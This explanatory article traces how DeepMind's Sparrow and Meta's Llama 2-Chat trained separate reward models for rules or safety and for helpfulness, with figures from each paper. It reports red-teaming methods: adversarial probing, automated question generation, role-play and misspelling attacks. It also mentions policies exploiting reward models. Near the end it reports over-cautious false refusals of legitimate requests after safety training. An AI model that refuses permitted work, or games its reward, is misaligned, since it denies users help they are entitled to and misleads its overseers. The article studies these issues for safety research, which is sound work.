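When people tried to make the final Sparrow break a specific rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often, according to Google DeepMind. The test covered 18 of the rules. Because people were deliberately trying to make Sparrow break a rule, the 8% does not estimate how often it would break one in ordinary use.

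Raters measured helpfulness by comparing each model with two versions of the baseline, one that always searched and one that never did. This avoided penalising or rewarding a model simply for showing evidence. The dialogues began with 200 questions or remarks, half from a public dataset and half from earlier conversations. Combining reinforcement learning with reranking of eight answers gave the best results for both preference and resistance to probing.

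Search also helped make Sparrow's answers more accurate. When Sparrow provided evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. In a smaller check, the researchers themselves reviewed 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the baseline without search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's factual answers as true or mostly true, compared with 63% of the baseline's.

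Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggested several reasons. Sparrow could often find persuasive web pages to support medical advice or even stereotypes, and to protect their raters, the researchers had collected less data on these rules. Many raters in the preference task had also never done the rule tasks and might unknowingly have chosen answers that broke a rule.

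This last explanation shows a weakness of collecting the judgements separately. A rater who doesn't know the rule against medical advice may choose an answer because its advice is useful. The preference reward then encourages behaviour that the rule reward is supposed to discourage. A rule with less data also has a less reliable classifier. Averaging over many rules weakens each classifier's effect on the reward, which may have contributed to these failures, though the researchers did not list it as a cause.

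The rules also could not detect problems that appear only across many conversations, because the reward models judged one dialogue at a time. For example, a model might never insult women scientists but rarely mention them when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could increase such biases. On Winogender, a test of how models connect pronouns to people in a sentence, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means always following the stereotype.

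### Specific rules or one general rule?

The researchers also tested whether specific rules worked better than a single general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". They collected 538 dialogues in which people tried to break one specific harm rule and 540 in which people tried to break the general one. Instructions for the general task included the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged the dialogues against the specific rules and the general rule, with two people judging each rule in each dialogue.

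People told to target a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than people looking for harm in general. The difference was particularly clear for financial advice, which the second group seldom thought to ask for. Specific instructions let the researchers direct raters towards violations for which they had little data.

Raters also agreed more often when they judged specific rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They combined each rater's specific judgements into one answer about whether the dialogue had broken *any* specific harm rule. Agreement on that answer was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59), compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule. Even at 0.53, raters disagreed often enough to leave considerable noise in the training data.

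The general rule still helped find harms that no specific rule covered. At least 19 dialogues aimed at it exposed such harms, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Dialogues like these could therefore help developers decide which specific rule to write next.

Finally, the researchers compared two classifiers on the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. One classifier estimated the probability that each rule had been broken and used the highest as its overall score. The other learned a single label for whether the dialogue had broken any rule.

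Glaese and colleagues measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it would give a randomly chosen violating dialogue a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one. The rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69. The rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it, which is useful when collecting more data means exposing more people to harmful text.

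Part of this advantage may have come from how the researchers built the classifiers. The rule-by-rule version used the language model's existing ability to answer a written question with "Yes" or "No". The general version used a new output layer that had to learn its task from a few hundred dialogues. Because the experiment changed both the form of the question and how the model answered it, it can't isolate the benefit of specific rules.

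The results support asking specific questions about harm, but they don't show whether preferences and rules need separate reward models. Both classifiers predicted rule violations, and neither learned which answers people preferred. A developer could ask specific questions about harm and still train one network to predict both rule violations and preferences.

Anthropic later found that a general instruction can work well when an AI model supplies the judgements. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a preference model trained on AI judgements about specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, with one trained on AI judgements about what was best for humanity. At 175 billion parameters, the general model was only slightly worse at discouraging those traits. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular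 harms. The benefit of specific rules may therefore depend partly on who or what is judging. DeepMind's raters disagreed about what counted as harmful in general, but a large language model may be able to work out many of the details of a general instruction itself.

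## Where did DeepMind's separation of rules and preferences come from?

Glaese and colleagues credit Anthropic with Sparrow's three goals, and they credit OpenAI and earlier DeepMind projects with most of its methods. The DeepMind projects included GopherCite, a question-answering system that supports its answers with quotations from web pages, and an automated form of red-teaming, in which one language model is used to provoke harmful responses from another. Glaese and colleagues cite no one for the decision to train separate reward models for rules and preferences.

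| Part of Sparrow | Source that its builders name |
|---|---|
| Helpful, correct and harmless as the goals | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Form of the preference reward model | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Repeated cycle of rating and retraining | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Extra training signal for well-supported answers | GopherCite, 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning set-up | GopherCite and DeepMind's automated red-teaming, 2022 |
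| Reranking | Anthropic, 2021; GopherCite and Google's LaMDA, 2022 |
| Asking about a rule in words, with a yes-or-no answer | Several studies of training models on written instructions, 2020 to 2022 |
| Multiplying scores when reranking | Geoffrey Hinton's "product of experts", 2002 (loosely) |
| Separate rule and preference reward models | None |

The team may have thought of the split themselves, picked it up from work they cite for other reasons, or considered it too minor to need a source.

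### Signs of Anthropic's influence

Anthropic's influence is easiest to see in the wording. Glaese and colleagues borrow the helpful, honest and harmless scheme. They also write that preference and harmlessness "stand in opposition to each other", citing Anthropic's 2021 paper, and give the examples of an agent that always refuses and one that always engages. To show the trade-off, they plot each model by how often raters preferred it and how often people could make it break a rule.

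Bai and colleagues had written in April 2022 that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other", and had given a similar pair of examples. The match suggests that the DeepMind team also had the April paper in mind, although they cited the earlier one. But the shared phrase is better evidence of how the team described the trade-off than of why they built two kinds of reward model.

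The DeepMind researchers also compare their work with the April paper. They describe their reinforcement learning as similar to Anthropic's, but say their self-play, search, fine-grained rules and automated red-teaming go "beyond the proposals" of Bai and colleagues. They cite the paper to support the claim that a model can learn from raters who often disagree, and again when they report that training had almost no effect on Sparrow's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

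In Sparrow's appendix, DeepMind's researchers say that they extended the reinforcement learning scheme of GopherCite and the automated red-teaming project. Geoffrey Irving, who led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and was one of Sparrow's three supervisors, said in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that DeepMind had built the code for papers such as GopherCite and reused it for red-teaming with hardly any changes. Sparrow's resemblance to Anthropic's training method therefore doesn't show that DeepMind started from that method and added to it.

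Sparrow also did not use Anthropic's data. DeepMind trained Sparrow's preference reward models on 49,861 comparisons collected for the project and 23,412 (32% of the total) reused from GopherCite. Anthropic had released its helpfulness comparisons in April, but these lacked the web evidence that Sparrow's raters saw, so DeepMind had a practical reason to leave them out.

The remaining argument for influence concerns the split itself. Glaese and colleagues had read that a single reward model struggled with two conflicting goals, and they pointed out that Anthropic used a single one. They used more than one, as one would expect if Anthropic's finding had prompted the design.

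Other parts of the paper fit that account less well. The researchers criticise Anthropic and LaMDA together for using a broad definition of harm or a single reward model for all harms. They then compare specific rules with one general rule. If they had split the models to resolve Anthropic's conflict, the natural experiment would have been to compare separate reward models with a combined one, but they did not do this. They also describe the tension in their own results as "in line with" Anthropic's, which presents the earlier finding as agreeing with theirs, not as the reason for their design.

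### Why the team wanted rules

DeepMind's researchers justified the rules mostly by the difficulty of supervising a model well. Irving told Filan that careful instructions for raters can become too long and detailed for anyone to be expected to read and memorise. If a correct rating depends on several things, he suggested, it may be enough to remind the rater of the one that matters in that case. Sparrow's rule task follows this logic, since each rater dealt with one short rule per dialogue. Even when the researchers had dialogues re-rated for an experiment, they gave each rater at most five rules at a time.

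Glaese and colleagues also say that a primary goal of the rule mechanism was to let people outside the laboratory help decide how an agent should speak. After the release, Irving told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that DeepMind's researchers obviously could not decide the rules by themselves. He expected a later version to have many more rules, probably in a hierarchy, with general rules at the top and a lot of detail about particular cases. An outsider can read, dispute or rewrite a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice" much more easily than thousands of preference comparisons.

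Another advantage was that developers could change the balance between rules after collecting the data. If a label records which rule a dialogue broke, developers can later give that rule more weight, or rank it below another, without asking people to rate the dialogue again. They can't do this with a preference comparison, because the rater has already weighed everything and recorded only the result.

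All these reasons would have applied even if Anthropic had never reported a conflict. They don't depend on evasive answers or on reward models that score below chance, and Glaese and colleagues mention neither when explaining their rules. In its public announcement, Google DeepMind gave a simpler reason, that making the agent more useful was "only part of the story" and the researchers also had to constrain its behaviour to make it safe. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic, but a short post for general readers would probably have left out most sources anyway.

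However, these reasons explain the rules better than they explain the separate reward models. The split follows more directly from the two kinds of label, which differ in what the model reads and what it has to predict, so training separate models was more convenient. A single model was also possible, since GopherCite's reward model had learned from both comparisons and yes-or-no labels in the same network.

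The need for a useful and safe chatbot pushed every developer to handle harm somehow, but written rules weren't the only way to do it. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist whom VentureBeat asked about Sparrow, said that fixed rules are hard to scale and can miss rare cases, and that he would prefer a system that learned its rules and adjusted them over time. DeepMind's list of rules came partly from its interest in how people supervise machines.

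### Google's earlier separation of safety and quality

Google had already published a dialogue system that scored safety separately. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described it in *LaMDA* in January 2022, three months before Anthropic's report. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, then estimated the probability that each was safe, sensible, specific and interesting. It discarded any candidate whose safety probability fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

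quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three qualities, and another has 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Their totals are 4.1 and 3.3, so LaMDA would normally choose the first. But if only the first reply failed the safety check, LaMDA would choose the second, no matter how high the first reply's total was. In Sparrow, a high enough preference score could outweigh a probable rule violation.

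Glaese and colleagues knew this work well. They say their rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives, and in their experiment on general and specific rules they followed LaMDA's practice of listing specific harms in the instructions. LaMDA's team, like Sparrow's, had collected both ordinary and adversarial conversations and labelled them separately.

LaMDA still lacked much of what made Sparrow distinctive. Its raters labelled individual safety objectives, but its developers did not use those separate labels to reduce or measure violations. They collected no preference comparisons, and they used supervised learning and ranking rather than reinforcement learning, so the safety score never served as a reward. LaMDA scored its judgements separately, but one network produced all the scores, rather than a separate reward model for each.

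LaMDA came from Google, which in 2022 was a separate organisation from DeepMind under the same parent company, so it was not strictly DeepMind's earlier practice. But it scored safety and quality separately, which Anthropic's assistant did not. If DeepMind took this idea from a published system, LaMDA is therefore a more likely source than Anthropic's assistant.

### What DeepMind had by March 2022

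DeepMind researchers had studied the general problem of conflicting rewards two years earlier. In *A distributional view on multi-objective policy optimization* (2020), Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues considered tasks with several objectives measured in different units. A developer who adds such rewards together must choose weights that depend on the units. Their method instead calculated how the policy should change to improve on each objective separately, then trained the policy towards a combination of these changes. Developers could set how much each objective influenced the policy without accounting for its units.

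Francis Song, one of that paper's authors, also worked on reinforcement learning algorithms for Sparrow, according to its acknowledgements. Sparrow used a simpler method, normalising the scores and adding them. Glaese and colleagues cite the 2020 paper only when discussing a future plan to let developers adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. The paper shows that DeepMind had relevant expertise, but there is no sign that Sparrow's design was based on it.

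The link to DeepMind's research on toxic language is closer. In September 2021 Welbl, Glaese and colleagues published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which tested ways to make a language model's output less toxic. Automatic toxicity scores improved, but the models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed when the automatic classifier labelled the detoxified models' text as toxic. So DeepMind had its own evidence that safety measures can make a model less useful seven months before Anthropic's April 2022 report. This loss of usefulness was different from the evasiveness that Anthropic described, and it mainly affected particular groups.

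This research also gave DeepMind a reason to break harm into smaller parts. Glaese and colleagues cite it, among other work, for the point that broad terms like "toxicity" are ambiguous. They thank Johannes Welbl for discussions about "toxicity and rules", and everyone else they thank by name seems to have been a DeepMind colleague too. Six of the 2021 paper's ten authors also worked on Sparrow, including Amelia Glaese, who helped build the rule reward model.

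The rules drew on another DeepMind paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues published in December 2021. It described 21 risks in six areas. Sparrow's appendix traces the rules on stereotypes, hate, misinformation and pretending to be human to particular parts of that paper and to outside studies of abusive language and microaggressions. DeepMind based the helpfulness rules on failures it saw in the baseline model. None of the notes on the rules credits Anthropic, so DeepMind may have drawn on the helpful, honest and harmless scheme, but not for the content of individual rules.

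DeepMind had also used a harm classifier to train a language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, from February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write questions meant to provoke harmful answers from another. Irving told Filan that they could start with a prompt as simple as "List of questions to ask someone", generate about a million questions and use a classifier to find the answers that looked harmful. They then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier detected a harmful answer.

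Irving said the classifier did not have to be very accurate as long as it missed few real failures, because people could check the smaller set of answers it flagged. Sparrow's team adapted the prompt by adding words such as "medical", "legal" or "sexual" before "questions", and used the results as training conversations. They also, in effect, reversed the classifier's role by rewarding the policy for avoiding violations.

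GopherCite followed in March 2022, in a paper by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues called *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*. Raters compared its answers and also judged whether each was plausible and supported by its quotation. A reward model trained on those judgements supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. On a set of questions from Reddit, raters judged 67% of answers plausible and supported when GopherCite answered every question, and 80% when it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores. All four of Sparrow's lead authors had worked on GopherCite.

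DeepMind also had a precedent for running several reward models efficiently. Irving told Filan that the team often trained only about 20% of a model's layers, the same proportion as in Sparrow. In work on measuring a reward model's uncertainty, he and Adam Gleave had considered training several reward models and comparing their predictions. Irving calculated that ten copies of Chinchilla's trainable layers would take too much memory. Those copies would all have predicted the same preference, so the project is not a precedent for separating goals, but it shows that DeepMind was already considering how much memory multiple reward models would need.

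By the end of March 2022, DeepMind had trained language models against a reward model for human preferences and against a harm classifier, using much the same code. It also had a classification of harms from which to write rules, and it could read about LaMDA's separate safety score. Combining these was a modest step for the same team, so DeepMind could plausibly have developed the separation independently. But laboratories often don't take modest steps until something prompts them, and Anthropic's paper could have been the prompt.

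### When did work on the rule model begin?

Anthropic published its report on the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness on 12 April 2022. Glaese and colleagues don't say when work on Sparrow began, but some details of their data help narrow it down.

Part of Sparrow's preference data, the GopherCite comparisons, existed before Anthropic's report, since the GopherCite paper appeared in March. But these comparisons contain no rule labels. The rule data came from 14,576 adversarial dialogues. The researchers don't date these dialogues, but they say they collected them from many models as the project progressed and turned to the more harmful rules later.

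The number of ratings per rule is indirect evidence that the rule reward model did not begin as an answer to Anthropic's conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Of about 27,500 ratings, 43% concerned four rules against claiming feelings, a body, a human identity or a relationship with the user. The five rules on hate and harassment received only 9%, partly because the researchers limited raters' exposure to upsetting material. Much of the early rule work therefore seems to have dealt with a chatbot pretending to be a person, which had little to do with the bank robberies and toxic language in Anthropic's harmlessness task.

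Irving's team was working on its classifiers within about eleven weeks of Anthropic's paper. In an interview published on 1 July 2022, he told Filan that in "downstream work" his team was repeatedly attacking models, showing the possible failures to people and using their judgements to improve the classifiers. He didn't name Sparrow, but the description closely matches how its rule model developed. He mentioned Flamingo, a DeepMind model announced on 28 April, as recent, so he and Filan probably recorded the interview in May or June. The classifier work may have started well before Anthropic's paper or soon after it.

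The amount of data doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic collected its last batch of 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in about five weeks. At that rate, Sparrow's 49,861 new comparisons would have taken about eleven weeks, and Sparrow's paper came out 23 weeks after Anthropic's. Even with the adversarial dialogues and several rounds of training, DeepMind could have collected all the new data after April. A team of 34 authors probably began planning earlier, but its plan for a dialogue agent may not have included a separate rule model.

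Glaese and colleagues attribute the opposition between preference and harmlessness to Anthropic's first assistant paper, which appeared in December 2021. If they designed the rule model in, say, February 2022, that paper could have influenced them, although the April measurements could not have. Ruling out any influence from Anthropic's published work would require evidence that they settled on the design before December 2021.

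### Shared people and papers

Some of the resemblance between Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant predates Anthropic. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, asked which behaviour was better, and used the choices to train agents by RLHF. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped to found Anthropic and co-wrote its April 2022 paper.

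Irving belonged to the same group at OpenAI. With Amodei, Brown, Christiano and others, he wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied the method to text. Glaese and colleagues say their preference reward models have the same form as those in that paper. So Sparrow's preference model and Anthropic's come from the same line of work, and neither laboratory needed to copy the other to train a model on comparisons.

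Irving also brought a research agenda to DeepMind and continued it there. He told Filan that he, Christiano and Amodei had been designing safety methods in which people and machines talk through problems, and by then needed to test them with real language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists him among the four main researchers on an OpenAI project in the second half of 2019 that studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts.

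Earlier that year Irving had written *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Amanda Askell, later the first author of Anthropic's 2021 assistant paper. They argued that training AI on human judgements requires experiments on how well people judge. Glaese and colleagues cite that argument when they call for more cognitive science. In May 2022 *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) advertised for researchers with backgrounds in cognitive science as well as machine learning. The concern with what a rater can reasonably judge, which shaped Sparrow's short rules, thus came partly from work Irving had done with a future Anthropic researcher.

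Ideas also continued to pass in the other direction. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a project involving a collaborator at Anthropic. It traces the project's approach to a paper on debate between AI systems by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and to related work by Irving and Askell. Ethan Perez, the first author of DeepMind's automated red-teaming paper, later joined Anthropic.

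This shared background explains the comparisons, the form of the reward model and the interest in human judgement. It doesn't explain DeepMind's separate rule model, because Anthropic's researchers had learned from the same papers and colleagues but kept a single reward model. It also makes private influence harder to rule out. Irving had written papers with Amodei and Askell, and they could have discussed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before either laboratory published. No published account describes such a conversation, and if one took place, ideas could as easily have passed from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way.

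## How did Llama 2 use its helpfulness and safety reward models?

Llama 2-Chat is a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained its helpfulness and safety reward models mainly on preference comparisons (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Unlike Sparrow's rule reward model, Meta's safety reward model gave each answer a single overall score.

Llama 2-Chat began as Llama 2, a model trained to predict text. Meta's researchers fine-tuned it on 27,540 written examples of good answers, then trained five successive versions with RLHF. A reward model can quickly become less accurate when the model being trained starts to produce unfamiliar kinds of answers, so before each new round the researchers gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers and used them to update the reward models.

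### Two streams of comparisons

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, set to different levels of randomness, to make them more varied. The annotator also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure").

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, partly to give annotators specific guidelines for each. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well an answer fulfilled the user's request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safest answer. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might therefore win a helpfulness comparison but lose a safety one.

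The safety guidelines covered three kinds of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. They also listed ways of attacking a model, such as false premises, role play and deliberate misspelling. Under the guidelines, a good answer first deals with any immediate danger, then explains the risks of the request and adds further information if possible. Unlike Anthropic's raters, Meta's annotators chose the safer of the two answers, so a preferred answer could show how to handle a dangerous request well.

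The safety annotators also labelled whether the answers were safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so about 44% of the answers in the safety data were unsafe.

Meta left out of its safety data every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because the researchers believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. In the remaining comparisons between a safe and an unsafe answer, the safe answer always ranked above the unsafe one, however unhelpful it was.

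Meta gathered 5,561 comparisons in the first weekly batch and 249,356 in the fourteenth. Its total of 1,418,091 was nearly nine times what Anthropic had reported in April 2022. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a newsletter post from the week of the release, estimated that the preference data had cost Meta about $8 million. As the policy improved, the comparisons became harder to judge because annotators more often found the two answers almost equally good.

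### A margin for clear preferences

Both reward models started from a version of the chat model. The researchers replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They wanted the reward models to have the same knowledge as the policy, because a reward model with less knowledge might have favoured invented facts.

The ordinary pairwise loss makes no use of the annotator's grade. It treats an answer that is negligibly better in the same way as one that is significantly better. Touvron and colleagues therefore subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

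loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

Meta tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. From the clearest preference to the weakest, the smaller margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

If the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, the loss with no margin is about 0.31. If the annotator called the chosen answer significantly better, the small margin raises the loss to 0.69 and the large margin to 2.13. Training then pushes the two scores further apart, even though the model had already ranked the answers correctly.

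The margin improved accuracy modestly. On comparisons with a significantly better answer, accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin also made the model slightly worse at ranking answers of nearly equal quality and pushed scores towards the extremes. The researchers warned that this could affect later reinforcement learning, because the algorithms can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

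Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the data grew. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), using the strength of a preference in training has not become standard.

### An extra loss for unsafe answers

Safety posed a different problem because a pairwise loss doesn't teach a model whether either answer is acceptable. In 82% of Meta's safety comparisons, the two answers were both labeled safe or both labeled unsafe.

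The researchers added an auxiliary safety loss, an extra term that trained the model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. They then tested the safety reward model with and without it:

| Measure on Meta's safety test set | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when only the chosen answer was safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy when both answers were safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
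| Accuracy when both answers were unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Average accuracy | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 (recall) | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The model became only slightly better at ranking answers, but much better at giving unsafe answers a low score. The second improvement mattered because Meta's reward formula compares the safety score with a fixed cut-off. Even a model that ranked answers perfectly would be unsuitable if its scores for unsafe answers were scattered across the whole range.

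The table also shows why the average accuracy looks poor. The model was right 94.3% of the time when it compared a safe answer with an unsafe one, but most of the comparisons were between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. Weighting the three accuracies by each category's share of the safety data gives an average of 64.7%, close to the 64.5% that Meta measured.

### What each model learned from

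Neither reward model learned from only one kind of comparison. Meta's researchers tried many mixtures before settling on these:

| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Equal parts sampled from Meta's safety comparisons and from public datasets |
| Safety | All of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons from Meta and public datasets, making up 10% of the mixture |

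The public datasets included Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, along with comparisons of summaries and internet forum answers. Meta relied on public data to train its first reward models while its own collection was still small. The researchers later kept the public data because they saw no sign that it did harm and thought more varied data might make it harder for the policy to exploit weaknesses in the reward models.

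Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety reward model's training mixture and was especially useful for ranking two safe answers. That makes sense, since a model trained only to recognise danger has little basis for ranking one harmless answer above another. Including this data also meant that Meta's safety score partly measured the quality of an answer.

### Choosing which score to use

Meta used its reward models in two training methods. Up to the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, the researchers relied only on rejection sampling. They used the reward models to pick the best answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained both that model and the smaller chat models on those answers. After the fourth version, they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

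For PPO, the researchers needed one reward per answer. Both reward models gave scores between 0 and 1, and Meta had tagged the prompts in its training set that might lead to unsafe answers. The formula selected a score as follows:

- if the prompt had a safety tag, or the safety score was below 0.15, selected score = safety score;
- otherwise, selected score = helpfulness score.

For example, a prompt with no tag might have two possible answers. The first scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Its safety score is below the cut-off, so its selected score is 0.10. The second scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.40 for safety. Its safety score is above the cut-off, so its selected score is 0.6. The second answer therefore ranks higher, even though the first is much more helpful.

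If the first answer had scored 0.16 for safety, it would have passed the cut-off, its selected score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.9, and it would have won easily. Once an answer to an untagged prompt passes the cut-off, a higher safety score does not raise its selected score. If the prompt had been tagged, the two answers would have received their original safety scores of 0.10 and 0.40, and helpfulness would have had no direct effect. Sparrow's averaging let a high preference score make up for a probable rule violation, whereas Meta's formula gave an answer no credit for helpfulness if its safety score was below 0.15.

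Even with the cut-off, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.12 would beat a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The formula compares the two scores directly, as if they were on the same scale, which a pairwise loss alone does not guarantee. Touvron and colleagues did check both models' scores against people's ratings of answers on a seven-point scale, and found that the scores generally rose with the ratings.

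### Where Meta set the cut-off

On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off of 0.15 caught 55% of the unsafe answers (recall), and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe (precision).

In the test of the auxiliary loss, a cut-off of 0.5 caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, but it would also have flagged more safe answers than 0.15. Meta chose 0.15 so that it would seldom penalise a safe and helpful answer, though this meant missing many unsafe answers to untagged prompts. The tags partly made up for these misses, because Meta always used the safety score for tagged prompts.

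These figures come from answers to prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour. Ordinary prompts produce unsafe answers much less often, so a larger share of the flagged answers would be false alarms, unless the safety model also made fewer mistakes on those prompts.

### Rescaling the reward

Before using the selected score, the researchers rescaled it in two steps. They first applied the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid and spreads out scores near 0 and 1. In the example above, 0.10 becomes −2.20 and 0.6 becomes 0.41. They then "whitened" the results, which normally means the same kind of normalisation that Sparrow's builders used. The final reward was

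reward = whitened logit of the selected score − β · D,

where D is the policy's drift, as in Anthropic's formula. The weight β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Rescaling made training more stable and kept the score in proportion to the drift penalty.

Meta selected one of the two scores instead of adding them, so the balance between helpfulness and safety depended on the tags and the cut-off rather than on weights.

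### Other uses for a separate safety score

Having a separate safety reward model also helped Meta with context distillation. The researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This improved many bad answers but made some good ones vague or preachy, so the researchers kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

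The two scores also let Meta's researchers track helpfulness and safety separately from one version to the next and use human raters mainly to check the major versions. The researchers also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data, in case the policy had only learned to raise its scores on Meta's own reward models without giving better answers. They saw no divergence between the two kinds of score.

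### How accurate were the two models?

The researchers tested each reward model on comparisons held out from training. The table gives the share of those comparisons in which each model ranked the annotator's choice higher.

| Test comparisons | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
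| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

On Meta's data, each reward model was more accurate on its own subject. The safety model was 7.0 percentage points less accurate than the helpfulness model on helpfulness, but the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points less accurate on safety. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained for this task, chose the annotators' preferred answer in 58.1% of the safety pairs and 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs.

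The auxiliary loss accounted for part of that 1.7-point gap. Without it, the safety model scored 63.7%, less than one point above the helpfulness model. So the different mix of data had little effect, on average, on how well a model ranked answers for safety.

However, the averages understate the benefit of specialising because they include many pairs that even people found hard to tell apart. When annotators called one answer significantly better, the safety model was right on 94.3% of safety comparisons and the helpfulness model on 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many mistakes. On equally clear helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right on 80.7% and the safety model on 64.6%. Both models were close to guessing on pairs that differed negligibly, but Touvron and colleagues argued that clear cases matter most for improving the policy.

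Neither of Meta's models scored below 50% on the other's subject, whereas Anthropic's single-goal reward models had. But Meta trained both of its models on helpfulness and safety comparisons, so each was a combined model with a different balance of the two.

For the same reason, the results are not a clean test of whether two reward models are better than one. That would require training a single model of the same size on all the data, with the same extra losses, and comparing it with the pair. The closest equivalent in Meta's tests is the helpfulness reward model, which was trained on both helpfulness and safety comparisons and came close to the safety model's average. But it was not designed to judge safety, and a more even mixture of the two might have narrowed the gap further or made the model worse at judging helpfulness.

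An appendix on the tension between safety and helpfulness does not fill this gap. The researchers plotted both models' scores for answers from the safety test set. Some safe answers scored high for safety and low for helpfulness, while some unsafe answers scored low for safety and high for helpfulness. The researchers chose two examples to illustrate the conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

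The plots and examples show that the two models measured different things, but one network might still have learned both. A single model could give high scores to both the Ponzi explanation and a refusal to help with fraud. The examples also show how much a tag could change the score. Under Meta's formula, the Ponzi explanation would receive 0.98 without a tag and 0.21 with one.

### More safety data, more refusals

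Meta's researchers also tested whether safety training made the assistant less helpful. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. For each mixture they fine-tuned Llama 2 for two epochs (passes through the data), then scored the resulting model's answers with the two reward models. Because this procedure resembled their supervised training, the experiment is better evidence of the effect of safety data than of the effect of the reward formula.

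As the share of safety data grew, the average safety score rose substantially and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which the researchers suggested was because they already had enough helpfulness data. They also compared two versions trained with RLHF, one with adversarial prompts and one without. The version trained with adversarial prompts gave safer answers and was not noticeably less helpful.

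When the researchers talked to the models, they noticed that the versions trained on more safety data answered some harmless questions more cautiously. The averages didn't show this. To measure it, they trained a classifier to detect refusals and counted false refusals, where the model turned down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern.

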